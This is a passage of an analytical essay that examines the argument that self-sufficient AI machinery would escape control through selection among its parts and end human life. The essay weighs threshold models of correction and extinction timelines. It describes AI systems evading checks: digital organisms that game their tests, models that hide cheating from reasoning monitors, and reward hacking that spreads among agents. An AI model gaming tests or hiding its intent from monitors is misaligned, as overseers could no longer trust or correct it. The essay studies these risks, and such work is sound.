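Boudry and Friederich have a stronger answer for a world in which humans no longer do the selecting. They argue that intelligent machines could plan their own evolution with more foresight than human breeders ever had, and they ask why a superintelligence would leave its successors to blind selection when it could design them. This is a serious objection to Landry and Ellen for any trait the machinery monitors and tries to control.

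The comparison with domestication is much less reassuring about human survival. Domestication produces what the breeder wants, so machines that bred machines would protect people only if they already cared about people. A dog breeder also stands outside the population of dogs, whereas the hardware that makes the machinery's choices wears out with the rest of the machinery. Anything that biases how that hardware is replaced could also bias later choices.

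Traits that nobody monitors remain subject to blind selection, no matter who does the breeding. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Ellen, again posting as Remmelt (2025), argued in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* that evolution works through all of the machinery's physical interactions, while a control program works only through what it computes. Control may not outperform evolution everywhere, even if evolution is the less intelligent process. That seems correct, and the domestication argument doesn't address it, although many unmonitored traits may be harmless.

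Traits bred into the machines would persist for a while after people stopped controlling the breeding. A reader of Boudry noted that feral dogs, which choose their own mates, still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them.

### The estimate of under 500 years

In line with Landry's estimate of under 500 years, *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* puts human extinction at most hundreds of years away once such machinery exists, and gives four main reasons:

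- The machinery would start with abilities that took billions of years to evolve in humans, including the ability to kill people on a large scale.
- It could copy code in milliseconds and make new parts in weeks, while a human generation takes decades.
- It would also learn and act faster than people, so its effects on the world would grow faster.
- The present world is far from ideal for its hardware, so it would alter its surroundings in larger steps than humans do.

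Ellen expects these factors to compound. They are good reasons to think that machines would evolve faster than living things, which took at least 3.4 billion years to produce a species able to kill its own members everywhere on Earth. But even a process a thousand times faster would still take millions of years.

Hendrycks rightly says that generations matter more than years, and that millions or billions of AI generations could fit into a human lifetime. Yudkowsky's formula shows how widely the results can vary. The table gives the time a single variant needs to take over a population of 100,000, with a slight adjustment to the formula for the largest advantage:

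| Advantage | Generations | New generation every 5 years | Every 4 weeks | Every second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 23,000 | 115,000 years | 1,800 years | 6 hours |
| 3% | 768 | 3,800 years | 59 years | 13 minutes |
| 30% | 88 | 440 years | 7 years | 1.5 minutes |

Software might belong in the last column, but hardware probably belongs nearer the first. A factory may need only weeks to make a part, but in a population of constant size a new part can be added only when an old one fails or the machinery scraps it. If parts last five years, 500 years is only 100 generations.

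Ellen rejects calculations of this kind because, as he rightly says, no variant has a fixed advantage. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people from malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease, and the gene brings no benefit where there is no malaria. However, an advantage that comes and goes usually slows a takeover, except when a rare disaster wipes out nearly everyone else. His objection therefore undermines the figure of 768 generations but doesn't support a figure of 500 years.

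He also argues that human energy use has followed an exponential curve for about 1,000 years and that, if it continues, waste heat will make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. Lead melts at 327 °C. Ignoring the greenhouse effect, an Earth that hot would radiate nearly 200,000 times the power humanity uses now. Reaching that level in 400 years would take growth of about 3% a year. At that rate, all of humanity would have used only a few watts 1,000 years ago, so past energy use cannot have followed the same curve. The trend also has nothing to do with selection among parts. It would be just as fatal to a human economy that never stopped growing, and machinery that stopped growing would avoid it.

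Ellen says he cannot calculate the rate. Landry and Sandberg had planned to work through some of the reasoning at the 2025 workshop in Louisville, but other discussions distracted them. A calculation would need to estimate how often the machinery replaces each kind of part, how much the parts' success varies because of unmonitored traits, and how faithfully successors inherit those traits. It would also need to estimate how far the traits must shift before people die, how quickly new variants appear, and how much of the change the machinery reverses.

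The other side has no such calculation either. Boudry writes in one essay that a desire for self-preservation could arise from thousands of generations of blind selection, but in *What Does AI Want?* that evolving such an instinct could take millions of rounds. If each generation or round takes five years, the first estimate implies thousands of years and the second implies millions.

### How much selection is unavoidable

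Some selection among the parts of a self-sufficient machine is practically certain. Its factories would record which pumps failed and build more of the ones that didn't. This would be useful because, as Ellen observes, engineers often find out what works only by trying several versions. Preventing selection altogether would require the machinery to stop selecting better parts over worse ones.

Step 3 of the argument requires only that some new parts act in more growth-oriented ways than the system intended. This is very likely when machinery that keeps learning builds and rebuilds trillions of parts over centuries.

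In step 4, selection favours growth-oriented parts over those that serve the original goals. This is almost true by definition if the parts differ in nothing else, since "growth-oriented" means that they tend to produce more of their kind. But some selection in their favour does not guarantee that they will replace the rest, as step 6 requires. Later parts must also inherit the tendency, and its advantage must persist and outweigh all opposing pressures.

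Given unlimited time, any lasting net advantage is enough for a variant to take over a large population, because the time needed, 2 ln N / s, is finite whenever s is above zero. But among a trillion parts with a five-year lifespan, a variant with a net advantage of one in 100 million would need about 28 billion years to take over, and the Sun has only about five billion left. One of Ellen's readers guessed that selection in a well-run superintelligence would be about that weak, with no measurable effect before the Sun dies. Nobody has the measurements to rule out this guess or Landry's 500 years. Even for present AI, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say that regulators still need a reproducible way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to require controls.

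The net advantage also depends on how the machinery handles unintended parts. In the chip plant, slightly retuning each new machine canceled the effect of a 50% advantage.

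## Whether correction can hold back selection

Retuning works because the chip plant measures how much solvent each machine uses. Suppose the 3-litre machines also leak a vapour that none of the plant's sensors detect, and that the loose seals that cause the leak make the machines last longer. The plant would keep building more of these machines, and the leak would grow with their number.

Ellen argues that this is true of every self-sufficient machine for at least one effect that would kill people. Control and selection both work through feedback, but a controller can act only on effects that its control loop can handle, while selection acts on every effect that helps some part to last or multiply. In *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, he calls this gap a strict inequality and says it would remain even if the controller had as much computing power and storage as the machinery it controls.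 He reasons that the machinery learns both by computing and by selection among its physical parts, while a control program learns only by computing.

Let S be the set of effects that selection can build on, C the effects that the controller can hold in check, and H the effects that would kill people if they grew. The inequality means that some members of S lie outside C. This seems right, but the argument requires an effect that is in both S and H but outside C. A leak of harmless vapour, for example, would satisfy the inequality without hurting anyone.

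One reader told Ellen that control over selection seemed contingent, since some minds in some worlds would manage it and others wouldn't. Ellen replied that anyone who thinks so must first show that selection towards unsafe effects is simple enough to model inside the machinery's own hardware. That asks too much, since farmers kept weeds down for thousands of years without any model of evolution. They only had to pull up weeds faster than the weeds could spread.

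### Removing what the controller can see

Ellen adds that correction makes matters worse in one respect, because it removes only the variants it can detect and so favours those that escape detection. A second mechanism that checks the first has the same effect. He gives the example of viruses, which selection keeps small because smaller ones escape the immune system more often.

A clearer case comes from rice fields in Asia, where farmers weeded by hand and pulled up whatever did not look like rice. One kind of barnyard grass now looks so much like a rice seedling that weeders easily miss it. *Genomic evidence of human selection on Vavilovian mimicry* (Ye et al., 2019) found that the Chinese form of this mimic split from its relatives about 1,000 years ago. The weeding itself produced the resemblance, without any intent on the plant's part, and more careful weeding would presumably have produced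 a closer one.

The weed lowers rice harvests in those regions but has not taken over the fields. Correction can make the remaining weeds harder to spot while still keeping their number down.

### How much removal is enough

Suppose a variant would grow by 3% per generation if nothing interfered, and the controller finds and removes a fraction d of its copies in each generation. The number of copies is then multiplied by

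1.03 × (1 − d)

The variant spreads only if this is above 1, which requires d to be below 1 − 1/1.03, or about 2.9%. A controller can therefore hold the variant back even if it misses 97 of every 100 copies in each generation.

| Copies removed per generation | Change per generation | After 500 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3% | 2.6 million times as many |
| 1% | +2% | 17,000 times as many |
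| 2.9% | almost none | about the same number |
| 5% | −2.2% | one 50,000th as many |
| 10% | −7.3% | none left |

Suppose the controller removes 10% of most variants each generation, but only 1% of a few that are harder to detect. The harder-to-detect variants grow about 17,000-fold in 500 generations, while the rest die out. If there are a million of the easily detected kind at the start and one of the harder kind, the two are equally common after about 145 generations, with about 17 of each. Selection has favored the harder kind, as Ellen predicts, but the total has still fallen from a million to 34. If the controller removed 5% of the harder kind each generation, that kind would die out too, even though its share of the total would rise at first.

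To stop a variant with advantage s from spreading, the controller must remove at least a fraction s/(1 + s) of its copies in each generation. That is half the copies for software that doubles each generation, but only about 0.1% for a part with an advantage of 0.1%. The difference helps the controller somewhat, because a variant that doubles is usually easier to notice than one that spreads slowly.

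New variants also keep appearing. If 1,000 of the easily detected kind arise in each generation, their number levels off at about 13,700, where removals balance arrivals. Each of these might change into a form that the controller removes at a rate of only 1%. If one in a million does so per generation, such a form appears about every 73 generations. Only about 4% of these forms take hold, because most die out by chance while they are rare. The chance that at least one takes hold within 500 generations would be about one in four. It would then need about 1,400 generations to make up half of a population of a trillion parts. Nobody knows the real figures, and a change in any of them could turn a negligible risk into a near-certain one.

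### What would keep a harmful variant hidden

Ellen's conclusion holds only if something guarantees that, in every design, at least one harmful variant will stay below the threshold long enough to kill people, whatever the controller tries. Ellen is right that most of the physical variation in hardware is too fine for the controlling code to detect, but the controller can also detect a variant by its effects. It can measure the vapour from the loose seal, or notice that people near the plant are ill.

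A variant that kills everyone must have very large effects on something people need, such as the temperature, the air or the food supply, and these effects become easier to measure as they grow. This counts against Ellen's argument, but there are important exceptions. The damage might appear long after its cause, or thousands of variants might each contribute a harmless amount. By the time anyone noticed, the effect might be irreversible, or the machinery might depend on the parts responsible.

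The history of refrigeration illustrates some of these difficulties. In the 1920s refrigerators used gases such as sulphur dioxide, which poisoned people when they leaked. Chlorofluorocarbons passed the tests for toxicity and fire, and from the early 1930s they replaced the older gases. Nobody tested their effect on the ozone layer. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the danger in 1974, British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit the chemicals in 1987. Much as Ellen would expect, the tests had favoured gases whose harm they did not cover, and those gases spread around the world for over forty years. Correction did eventually work, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

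People had time to respond because the damage built up slowly and was partly reversible. Machinery that tried thousands of new processes a year might make the same kind of mistake but do damage faster or more permanently. To prove that failure is certain, Ellen would have to show that every self-sufficient machine eventually makes a mistake its controller cannot catch in time.

Hiding can also put a variant at a disadvantage. A virus that stays small has room for few genes, and a weed that mimics rice cannot grow in whatever shape suits it best. If a variant gains 3% from its harmful trait but loses 4% by disguising it, it will not spread. Ellen's argument leaves out these disadvantages. Variants that are invisible only because no sensor covers their effects don't have them, so those are the ones to worry about.

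### Parasites, tumours and elephants

Ellen's main biological example is toxoplasma, the parasite that makes rats lose their fear of cats. He notes that it has infected about 30% of humans, most of whom don't know they have it. This is good evidence that a capable host can fail to eliminate a simple invader. But in most people the immune system confines the parasite to dormant cysts, and it becomes dangerous mainly when that defence fails, as in untreated AIDS. Ellen's standard for AI is survival, and by that standard the immune system usually succeeds against toxoplasma.

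Cancer is closer to what Ellen has in mind, because the threat comes from the body's own parts. A human body replaces hundreds of billions of cells a day, and any cell that starts dividing too fast has an advantage over its neighbours. The body repairs damaged genes, makes badly damaged cells destroy themselves, and uses immune cells to kill the ones that don't. These defences fail often enough that cancer causes about one in six deaths worldwide, though usually late in life.

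Cancer rates in elephants suggest that control can keep up with a hundredfold increase in the number of parts. An elephant has perhaps a hundred times as many cells as a human, and if each were as likely to turn cancerous as a human cell, nearly every elephant would get cancer. *Potential Mechanisms for Cancer Resistance in Elephants* (Abegglen et al., 2015) estimated that about 5% of elephants die of cancer, compared with 11–25% of people. Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die, while humans have one. Larger species seem to get somewhat more cancer than smaller ones, but far less than their number of cells would suggest.

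These defences arose as independent units joined into larger individuals. The evolutionary biologist Rainey, in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes how this has happened repeatedly, as when cells formed bodies. The parts gave up much of their autonomy and came to share one fate. The new individual needed ways to regulate conflict among the parts if they were related, and ways to align their interests if they were not. Rainey expects that AI lineages that reproduced independently could also develop interests that diverge from those of humans, and that keeping the two aligned would take policing, sanctions or a choice of partners.

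The death of the body does much to hold back selection among an animal's cells. Only eggs and sperm pass genes to the next generation, and each child starts again from a single cell, so a tumour normally dies with its host and has only one lifetime to become better at evading the body's defences. (Rare exceptions include a contagious tumour that has passed between dogs for thousands of years.) If machinery maintained itself for 500 years, its rogue parts would have all that time to become better at evading correction. The machinery could make a similar fresh start by rebuilding everything from stored designs, but it would lose what it had learned since those designs were stored.

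Elephants also gained their defences through selection among elephants. Rainey argues that a system that merely persists can learn and adapt, but selection can build up improvements to a whole system only if the whole reproduces. Rainey applies this to partnerships of humans and AI. Applied to a single machine that covers the planet, it would support Ellen's argument, because the parts would reproduce but the whole would not. Selection could then improve the parts that evade control without improving the controls, which the machinery would have to improve deliberately. Deliberate improvement can be very effective, as when vaccination eradicated smallpox, but it happens only if somebody or something aims for it.

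### Whether protecting people would be a handicap

Ellen also objects to the comparison with immune systems on evolutionary grounds. An immune system helps its body survive and reproduce, so on that front, he says, "evolution is firmly on our side". But a mechanism that stops machine parts from harming people uses up resources without benefiting the machinery. Ellen says the humans are the parasites in evolutionary terms, and he likens the mechanism to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria. He expects selection to eliminate the mechanism.

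This is a good reason not to be too reassured by elephants. But Ellen needs to explain how selection would eliminate the mechanism. If several machine economies competed, the ones that used no resources to protect people might grow faster. Within a single economy, a part's success depends on whether the machinery rebuilds it. If the chip plant scraps every machine that fails a safety inspection, passing the inspection is part of a machine's fitness, just as gentleness became part of a dog's.

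The inspectors are also parts, and they wear out. An inspector that checks less thoroughly may use less power and last longer, so the plant might build more like it, which would weaken every other safeguard. The plant could send deliberately faulty machines through the line and scrap any inspector that passed them. It would then have to keep lax inspectors below the threshold, as with other variants.

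Dakara, who debated Petillo and Landry at length, suggested making the machinery depend on human survival by building in a mechanism that would disable it if people came to harm. This dependence would be weaker than the ones that evolve between living partners, because any part that bypassed the mechanism would no longer depend on people. If instead the machinery truly could not run without people, it would not be self-sufficient.

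### Evidence from artificial systems

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria accidentally ran into selection for undetectability. Ofria worked with digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. In one experiment, he wanted to block every mutation that made them replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

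The organisms got faster anyway, because they had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test environment's inputs, which were always the same. Ofria then made the test inputs as random as those in the main environment, but the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster from then on. Ofria solved the problem by tracking speeds in the main environment and deleting any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

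This is the closest evidence from artificial systems to Ellen's mechanism, because the organisms inherited their differences and had no intentions. They got past two reasonable safeguards before a third, which measured the right quantity in the right place, stopped them. Ofria had the advantage of controlling the computer from outside and measuring only one number. Self-sufficient machinery would have to inspect itself, and no single number captures everything that could kill people.

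*Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in training. A monitor that read a model's written reasoning could detect cheating on coding tasks. But once the monitor's output counted towards the training reward, agents under strong optimisation kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid their intent, which made the reasoning a worse guide to what they did.

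In this case a training algorithm was adjusting a model, with no population of parts competing. The case still supports a more general form of Ellen's corollary, that pressure on a visible sign of bad behaviour can remove the sign and leave the behaviour. A controller for self-sufficient machinery would have the same problem if it judged parts by their own reports. It would do better to keep some measurements out of the process that decides which parts to rebuild, and use them only to check the other measurements.

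Behaviour can also spread without anyone building new parts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six commercial AI models and 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. An honest agent could submit a correct program or report the faulty test. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

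The share of agents that cheated rose from 7% when they worked alone to 94% when they could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. Rejecting the cheat lowered that share, but many agents still cheated. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the shared record also cheated. In the threshold model, d counts only the copies that stop spreading, so a controller that detects nearly every copy but leaves them in circulation can still have a low d.

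Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share stayed at 12%. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody warned them, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat, when 82% of agents still cheated.

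These results fit Ellen's point that machines can pass code and habits to one another far faster than factories can replace hardware. They don't show evolution, because the agents' parameters never changed, the experiments were short, and nothing selected for cheats that were harder to detect. Cheating also didn't always spread, and on a second problem in the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. One of the six models, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The spread of cheating in a machine economy might depend heavily on which models it ran and whether it deleted bad code or only labelled it.

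### The incompetent superintelligence

A commenter on Petillo's summary objected that the argument seems to assume "an incompetent superintelligence", one that has not devoted enough of its processing to monitoring and correcting these effects. A competent one, the commenter argued, would foresee the problem and use whatever resources it needed to prevent it. Petillo agreed that the machine would be literally incompetent, in that it could not keep the consequences of its actions within bounds. But Petillo rejected the implication that a better machine would succeed, since step 5 is meant to hold for any mind.

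In the threshold model, more effort helps with many variants, because more frequent inspections and better sensors raise d. Petillo's answer is right only about effects for which d stays below the threshold no matter how much effort the machinery makes. Such effects may exist, but Petillo assumes that they do and does not show that any of them would be lethal.

Another commenter defended Petillo's side by citing a Boeing 737 MAX that lost a panel in flight in January 2024 because workers had not refitted four bolts. Two earlier crashes of the same family of aircraft had killed 346 people and brought intense scrutiny to Boeing. The commenter argued that failures happen wherever nobody thought to look. This is a fair warning that general competence does not ensure attention to the right detail. However, nobody died, and regulators grounded similar aircraft until airlines had checked the bolts.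 Aviation can learn this way because one failure doesn't destroy every aircraft.

Dakara proposed that a superintelligence could protect its values with a hundred or even ten thousand layers of defence, each monitoring the others, so that evolution could change the values only if every layer failed at once. The superintelligence could also hire the best human hackers to attack copies of the system, and run thousands of long simulations to see whether any defence failed. Petillo granted that such a system could probably stop human hackers, but said that the relative strength of selection and control needed rigorous investigation.

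The value of the extra layers depends on whether they fail independently. If a single monitor catches the variant that grows by 3% per generation only 1% of the time, three independent monitors of that quality would be just enough to stop it spreading, and a hundred would remove 63% of its copies in each generation. But if all hundred miss the variant because they lack a sensor for the same vapour, they remove none of its copies, and a simulation that leaves out the vapour will not reveal the gap.

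## Whether the needs of machines are incompatible with human life

Escaping every control does not by itself make a variant harmful, so Landry and Ellen use the last four steps of their argument to explain why the escape would be fatal. They argue that parts that serve their own needs most efficiently replace the rest (step 6), that those needs are incompatible with the needs of living things (step 7), and that machines win where they compete with living things (step 8). They conclude that the machinery expands until it has destroyed all life (step 9).

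Petillo gives steps 7 and 8 only a few lines in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, calling step 7 uncontroversial and leaving the likelihood of step 8 to other writers. But needs can differ without being incompatible, as those of camels and codfish do, since both live on Earth. Let M be the set of conditions at the Earth's surface in which the machinery could maintain itself, and H the set in which humans could survive. Their needs differ if M ≠ H. They are incompatible on one planet only if M and H do not overlap, or if something drives the machinery out of the overlap.

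### What chips need and what bodies need

Ellen's main example in *The Control Problem* is temperature. A manufacturer has to heat silicon above 1,400 °C to melt it into an ingot, while computers run best in extreme cold, which lowers the electrical resistance of their wires. (Ellen writes "silicon dioxide", but that is quartz, which melts at about 1,700 °C.) A human body would burn at the higher temperature, and extreme cold would destroy its cells by freezing the water in them. Chip plants also use toxic chemicals such as arsine, a gas that adds traces of arsenic to silicon and kills almost at once at 250 parts per million.

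The human body depends on chemical reactions that can never stop, so it has to stay near 37 °C throughout life. A finished chip hardly reacts with anything, so it can work in places that would kill a person. Chips for cars typically work from −40 °C to 125 °C. Chips need no oxygen or water, and both can corrode them.

So M differs from H and is in many ways larger, but the two still overlap. Silicon melts inside a furnace while people stand next to it. Factories keep the rooms where they print circuits at about 21 °C, because small changes in temperature would spoil the pattern. Hundreds of thousands of people live around the chip plants of Hsinchu in Taiwan. On this evidence, a planet fit for people is also fit for machines.

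In *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, Ellen makes the better argument that most of the combinations of materials and energy the machinery could try fall outside what people can survive. Suppose survival depends on ten independent conditions, and people can bear only a tenth of the range that machines can bear in each. Then only one in 10 billion of the states open to the machinery is safe for people, and machinery that moved among those states at random would soon leave the safe ones. This explains why a loss of control would be deadly, but step 5 still has to show that control would be lost.

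### From a furnace to a planet

Ellen has to explain how local conditions would spread, because a furnace, for example, kills only someone who climbs into it. He accepts that machinery can control temperature and pressure locally but calls this misleading, because its parts would need countless other conditions, many of which the controller could not manage. He also thinks today's Earth is far from ideal for hardware, except perhaps in places such as mines, silicon refineries, cleanrooms and supercooled server racks. Selection would favour parts whose effects create more such places.

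The best precedent for step 9 is probably the rise of oxygen more than two billion years ago, when microbes that lived on sunlight changed the whole atmosphere without any plan. Oxygen was their waste product, and it was poisonous to much of the life of the time. But the change took hundreds of millions of years, and relatives of the older microbes still live in mud and in human intestines. On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry described AGI as the last ecological hazard, one that would permanently end all life. That is a much stronger claim than human extinction, since some microbes grow at 122 °C and others live kilometres underground.

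The growth of machinery may matter more than its chemistry. If machinery covered 1% of the land and expanded by 2% a year, it would cover all of it in about 230 years, whatever it was made of. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety*, Yen's summary of Landry's dialogue, considers whether chips made from carbon would be safer, and answers that humans outcompeted chimpanzees for resources despite being similar to them. This example supports step 8 but makes step 7 less important, because similar needs did not protect the chimpanzees.

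Ellen adds that humans would be useless to the machinery as workers but useful as "prey", from which it could take atoms and energy. But human bodies would be of little value to it, because all eight billion people together weigh about half a billion tonnes, and industry already extracts roughly 200 times as much material every year. Farmland, which covers more than a third of the world's land, would be much more valuable.

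### Whether waste heat would melt lead

A short calculation tests the claim by Ellen that waste heat will melt lead in under 400 years. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. Ignoring the greenhouse effect, a surface at absolute temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Lead melts at 327 °C, or 601 kelvin, which gives

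σ × 601⁴ ≈ 7,400 watts per square metre

Sunlight already supplies about 240 of these, so energy use would have to supply the other 7,160. Over the whole surface of the Earth, that comes to about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ watts, or 190,000 times the 19 terawatts or so that humanity uses now. If energy use grows by a fraction g each year, it reaches that level after

t = ln(190,000) / ln(1 + g)

years. The same method shows when waste heat alone would warm the Earth by 10 °C, which takes about 40 watts per square metre:

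| Growth in energy use | Earth 10 °C warmer | Lead melts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 700 years | 1,220 years |
| 2.3% a year | 310 years | 535 years |
| 3% a year | 240 years | 410 years |

In recent decades growth has mostly been between 1% and 2% a year, too slow for Ellen's date. But the middle column is the relevant one for human survival, because warming of 10 °C would make some densely populated regions too hot for people to survive outdoors. The greenhouse effect would make that warming come sooner. Ellen is right that energy use on Earth cannot keep growing exponentially for many centuries without killing people.

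The calculation assumes that growth never slows and that all the heat is released on Earth. It also assumes a source of energy far larger than any now in use, because reaching the melting point of lead would take about 30 times all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Machinery that ran on that sunlight could never make the Earth that hot, since the sunlight turns into heat anyway. That would take something like nuclear fusion, or energy beamed down from space. But solar power could still endanger people by taking sunlight from crops. At 2.3% growth, it would take about 385 years for demand to equal all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and the panels would have shaded out most crops long before then.

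The claim also fits badly with step 7. Ordinary silicon chips fail well below 327 °C, so an Earth that hot would be unsuitable for the machinery too. Each part might still gain by using more energy while the heat spread to all the others, much as each fishing boat gains by catching more from a shrinking stock. But the machinery would then need to limit its total energy use to keep working, and temperature is easy to measure.

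### A barrier that must never fail

In *No People as Pets*, Landry argues that only a perfect and permanent barrier, maintained by the machines, could protect people. As Yen explains, a gap could let in toxins or drain away air and water. Worse, a machine that got through even a tiny, brief gap could copy itself until it had consumed everything alive on the other side.

This seems to leave out how much a machine needs to reproduce. A robot that depends on a worldwide supply chain for its chips cannot multiply on the far side of a barrier. Even the NASA team's lunar factory would have taken a year to copy itself, which leaves time to find it and switch it off. Tiny replicators that needed only common materials would be much harder to stop. The barrier against anything slower does not have to be perfect, as long as repairs outpace damage.

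Landry's claim that people could offer the machines nothing in return for the barrier depends on the idea that all human trade derives from three markets: physical labour, intelligence and reproduction. Machines could work at temperatures and pressures that people cannot bear, would think at least as well as people, and would reproduce in factories, where human biology would not help.

Economists usually reply that trade can benefit both sides even if one is worse at everything. Suppose a machine can make 100 pumps or 100 sacks of flour in an hour, and a person can make 1 pump or 10 sacks. To make one sack, the machine gives up a whole pump, but the person gives up only a tenth of one. If the machine trades one pump for five of the person's sacks, both end up with more than they could have made alone.

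But the person's earnings may not cover the cost of staying alive. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, because their work no longer paid for their feed. Landry should claim that human work would be worth less to the machinery than the land and energy that humans use, which is quite likely to be true.

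The bigger weakness is that trade isn't the only reason to look after someone. People feed cats that never catch mice, and a machine might protect humans because its builders gave it that goal. Yen answers that machinery that keeps rewriting its code will eventually change or get around any such programming. Another question in the summary is whether the machinery could track the few measurements, such as temperature, that matter for human survival. Yen replies that it would have no economic reason to. This reply again assumes that trade is the only reason to look after humans, and the answer about rewriting code depends on control failing.

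### Landry's claim about metabolism

Landry tried to fill this gap in his reply to Linda, the commenter who had said that the dialogue did not address alignment. He reasoned that an agent must use energy to pursue a goal, so it must have some kind of metabolism. An aligned AI would have to spend its energy in ways that sustained humans as well as itself. He concluded that two agents will become aligned over time at least to the degree that they share a metabolism, and will diverge to the degree that they don't. He calls this "the general theory of alignment convergence". He expects machines to diverge from all organic life because they use different energy sources and a wider range of chemical elements.

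Biology offers little support for the idea that different needs make two kinds of life incompatible. Wolves share nearly all their metabolism with the deer they eat. Similar needs can also make two species rivals. In the 1930s the biologist Georgy Gause grew two similar species of single-celled animal on the same food, and one drove the other to extinction. Plants and animals coexist partly because their metabolisms differ, as plants release the oxygen that animals breathe.

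Landry could reply that plants and animals belong to one carbon cycle and depend on each other. That is true, but then their dependence protects them, rather than their similarity. Petillo bases the argument on dependence, saying that people have some hope of not destroying the natural world because they would die with it and have already seen what happens when a local environment collapses. Self-sufficient machinery would not be restrained in this way. This seems right, and it means that self-sufficiency removes an important safeguard, although it doesn't show that no other safeguard could replace it.

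### Room elsewhere

In the comments under *The Control Problem*, Mitchell Porter pointed out that the machines would have the rest of the solar system to work with. Ellen answered that this was like expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. She argued that some of the machinery would stay, and that the parts that skipped the resource-intensive journey would multiply. A reader of *The convergent dynamic we missed* suggested that an aligned superintelligence could keep most of its infrastructure on other planets and protect Earth from a distance. Ellen replied that this assumes the AI would stay aligned, which is the point in dispute.

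He is right that spreading into space would not empty the Earth. Fish remained in the sea after some of them evolved into land animals. But with space available, machines would give up less by leaving people alone. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, and a vacuum contains no oxygen or water to corrode hardware. If selection favours the conditions that hardware needs, most of the suitable places are off the Earth. Keeping growth off the Earth would still require enforcement, and therefore some form of control.

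### Symbiosis and self-restraint

Porter also noted that symbiosis has evolved before. Nearly every animal cell contains mitochondria, the descendants of bacteria that moved into another cell more than a billion years ago. Ellen replied that partnerships between organic creatures are weak evidence about partnerships with machines, whose economy would separate from the human one.

His definition rules out mutual dependence, because self-sufficient machinery needs nothing from people. It allows a one-sided arrangement, like that between barnacles and the whales they live on, which get no benefit from them but survive anyway. Petillo says that hybrids of human and machine would only move the conflict inside a single individual. Yet people live for decades with pacemakers, because the dangerous part of making them happens in a factory. It is harder to say whether selection would eventually eliminate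 the human half of a hybrid.

The reader who proposed moving to other planets also thought that an AI could copy itself onto biological hardware if it noticed the problem. Ellen answered that it would then no longer be artificial, unless its new parts were standardised, in which case the argument would still apply. The first half of this answer concedes quite a lot, because an AI that cared about people could protect them by turning itself into something the argument does not cover, if that were technically possible.

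Porter's best-known example is cattle in India. Most Hindus have refused to eat beef for many generations, though it would be useful food, so a machine civilisation might also keep a custom of leaving living things alone. Ellen objected that cows are mammals with much the same needs as people, that they give milk, and that some Indians slaughter them anyway. Ellen added that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, a short time in human evolution, and that machines would have to show restraint at a rate of virtually 100%.

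The point about time counts against Landry, because 4,000 years is eight times as long as he expects humanity to survive once such machinery exists. Near-perfect restraint is necessary only if nobody stops the exceptions. Many Indian states have laws against killing cows, and most of the machinery could likewise remove the few parts that broke the rule, provided it removed them faster than they spread. The objection about milk is stronger, because milk makes up for some of what it takes to keep a cow, while people in Landry's scenario would provide nothing useful in return for their upkeep.

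### What a reserve would cost

Petillo considers whether the machinery might stop before consuming the last pockets of life because they would be worth so little. Petillo calls this "grasping at straws", since selection acts on every part all the time, and says sceptics must explain why any place would stay off limits indefinitely. But someone who claims that extinction is certain has to show that no place could stay off limits indefinitely.

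By a rough estimate, reserving land for humans would slow a machine economy very little. Ten million people at 50 per square kilometre need 200,000 square kilometres, or about 0.13% of the world's land. Suppose the economy would grow by 3% a year without a reserve, and giving up this land lowers that rate proportionally, to about 2.996%. After 500 years it would be only about 2% smaller than a rival that had kept no reserve.

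Providing breathable air and a livable climate could take far more resources. If the machinery ruined the atmosphere, the reserve would have to be sealed, and sealed habitats are difficult to run. In 1991 eight people moved into Biosphere 2, a closed set of greenhouses in Arizona. Over the next 16 months the oxygen fell from about 21% to 14%, until the managers had to pump more in. Soil microbes were using up the oxygen, and the concrete was absorbing the carbon dioxide they produced, which hid the problem. Ellen's warning about innumerable conditions applies here.

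The alternative is to keep the whole planet habitable, which means limiting waste heat. By the radiation formula, 100 times today's energy use would warm the Earth by about 1 °C, and climate feedbacks might triple that. Energy use growing by 2.3% a year would reach this level in about 200 years. Machinery that stopped increasing its energy use at that point could fall far behind a rival that didn't stop, unless it continued growing in space. The pressure to abandon people would therefore come less from the land they occupy than from the limit their survival places on energy use everywhere else on Earth.

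### Losing influence without losing the air

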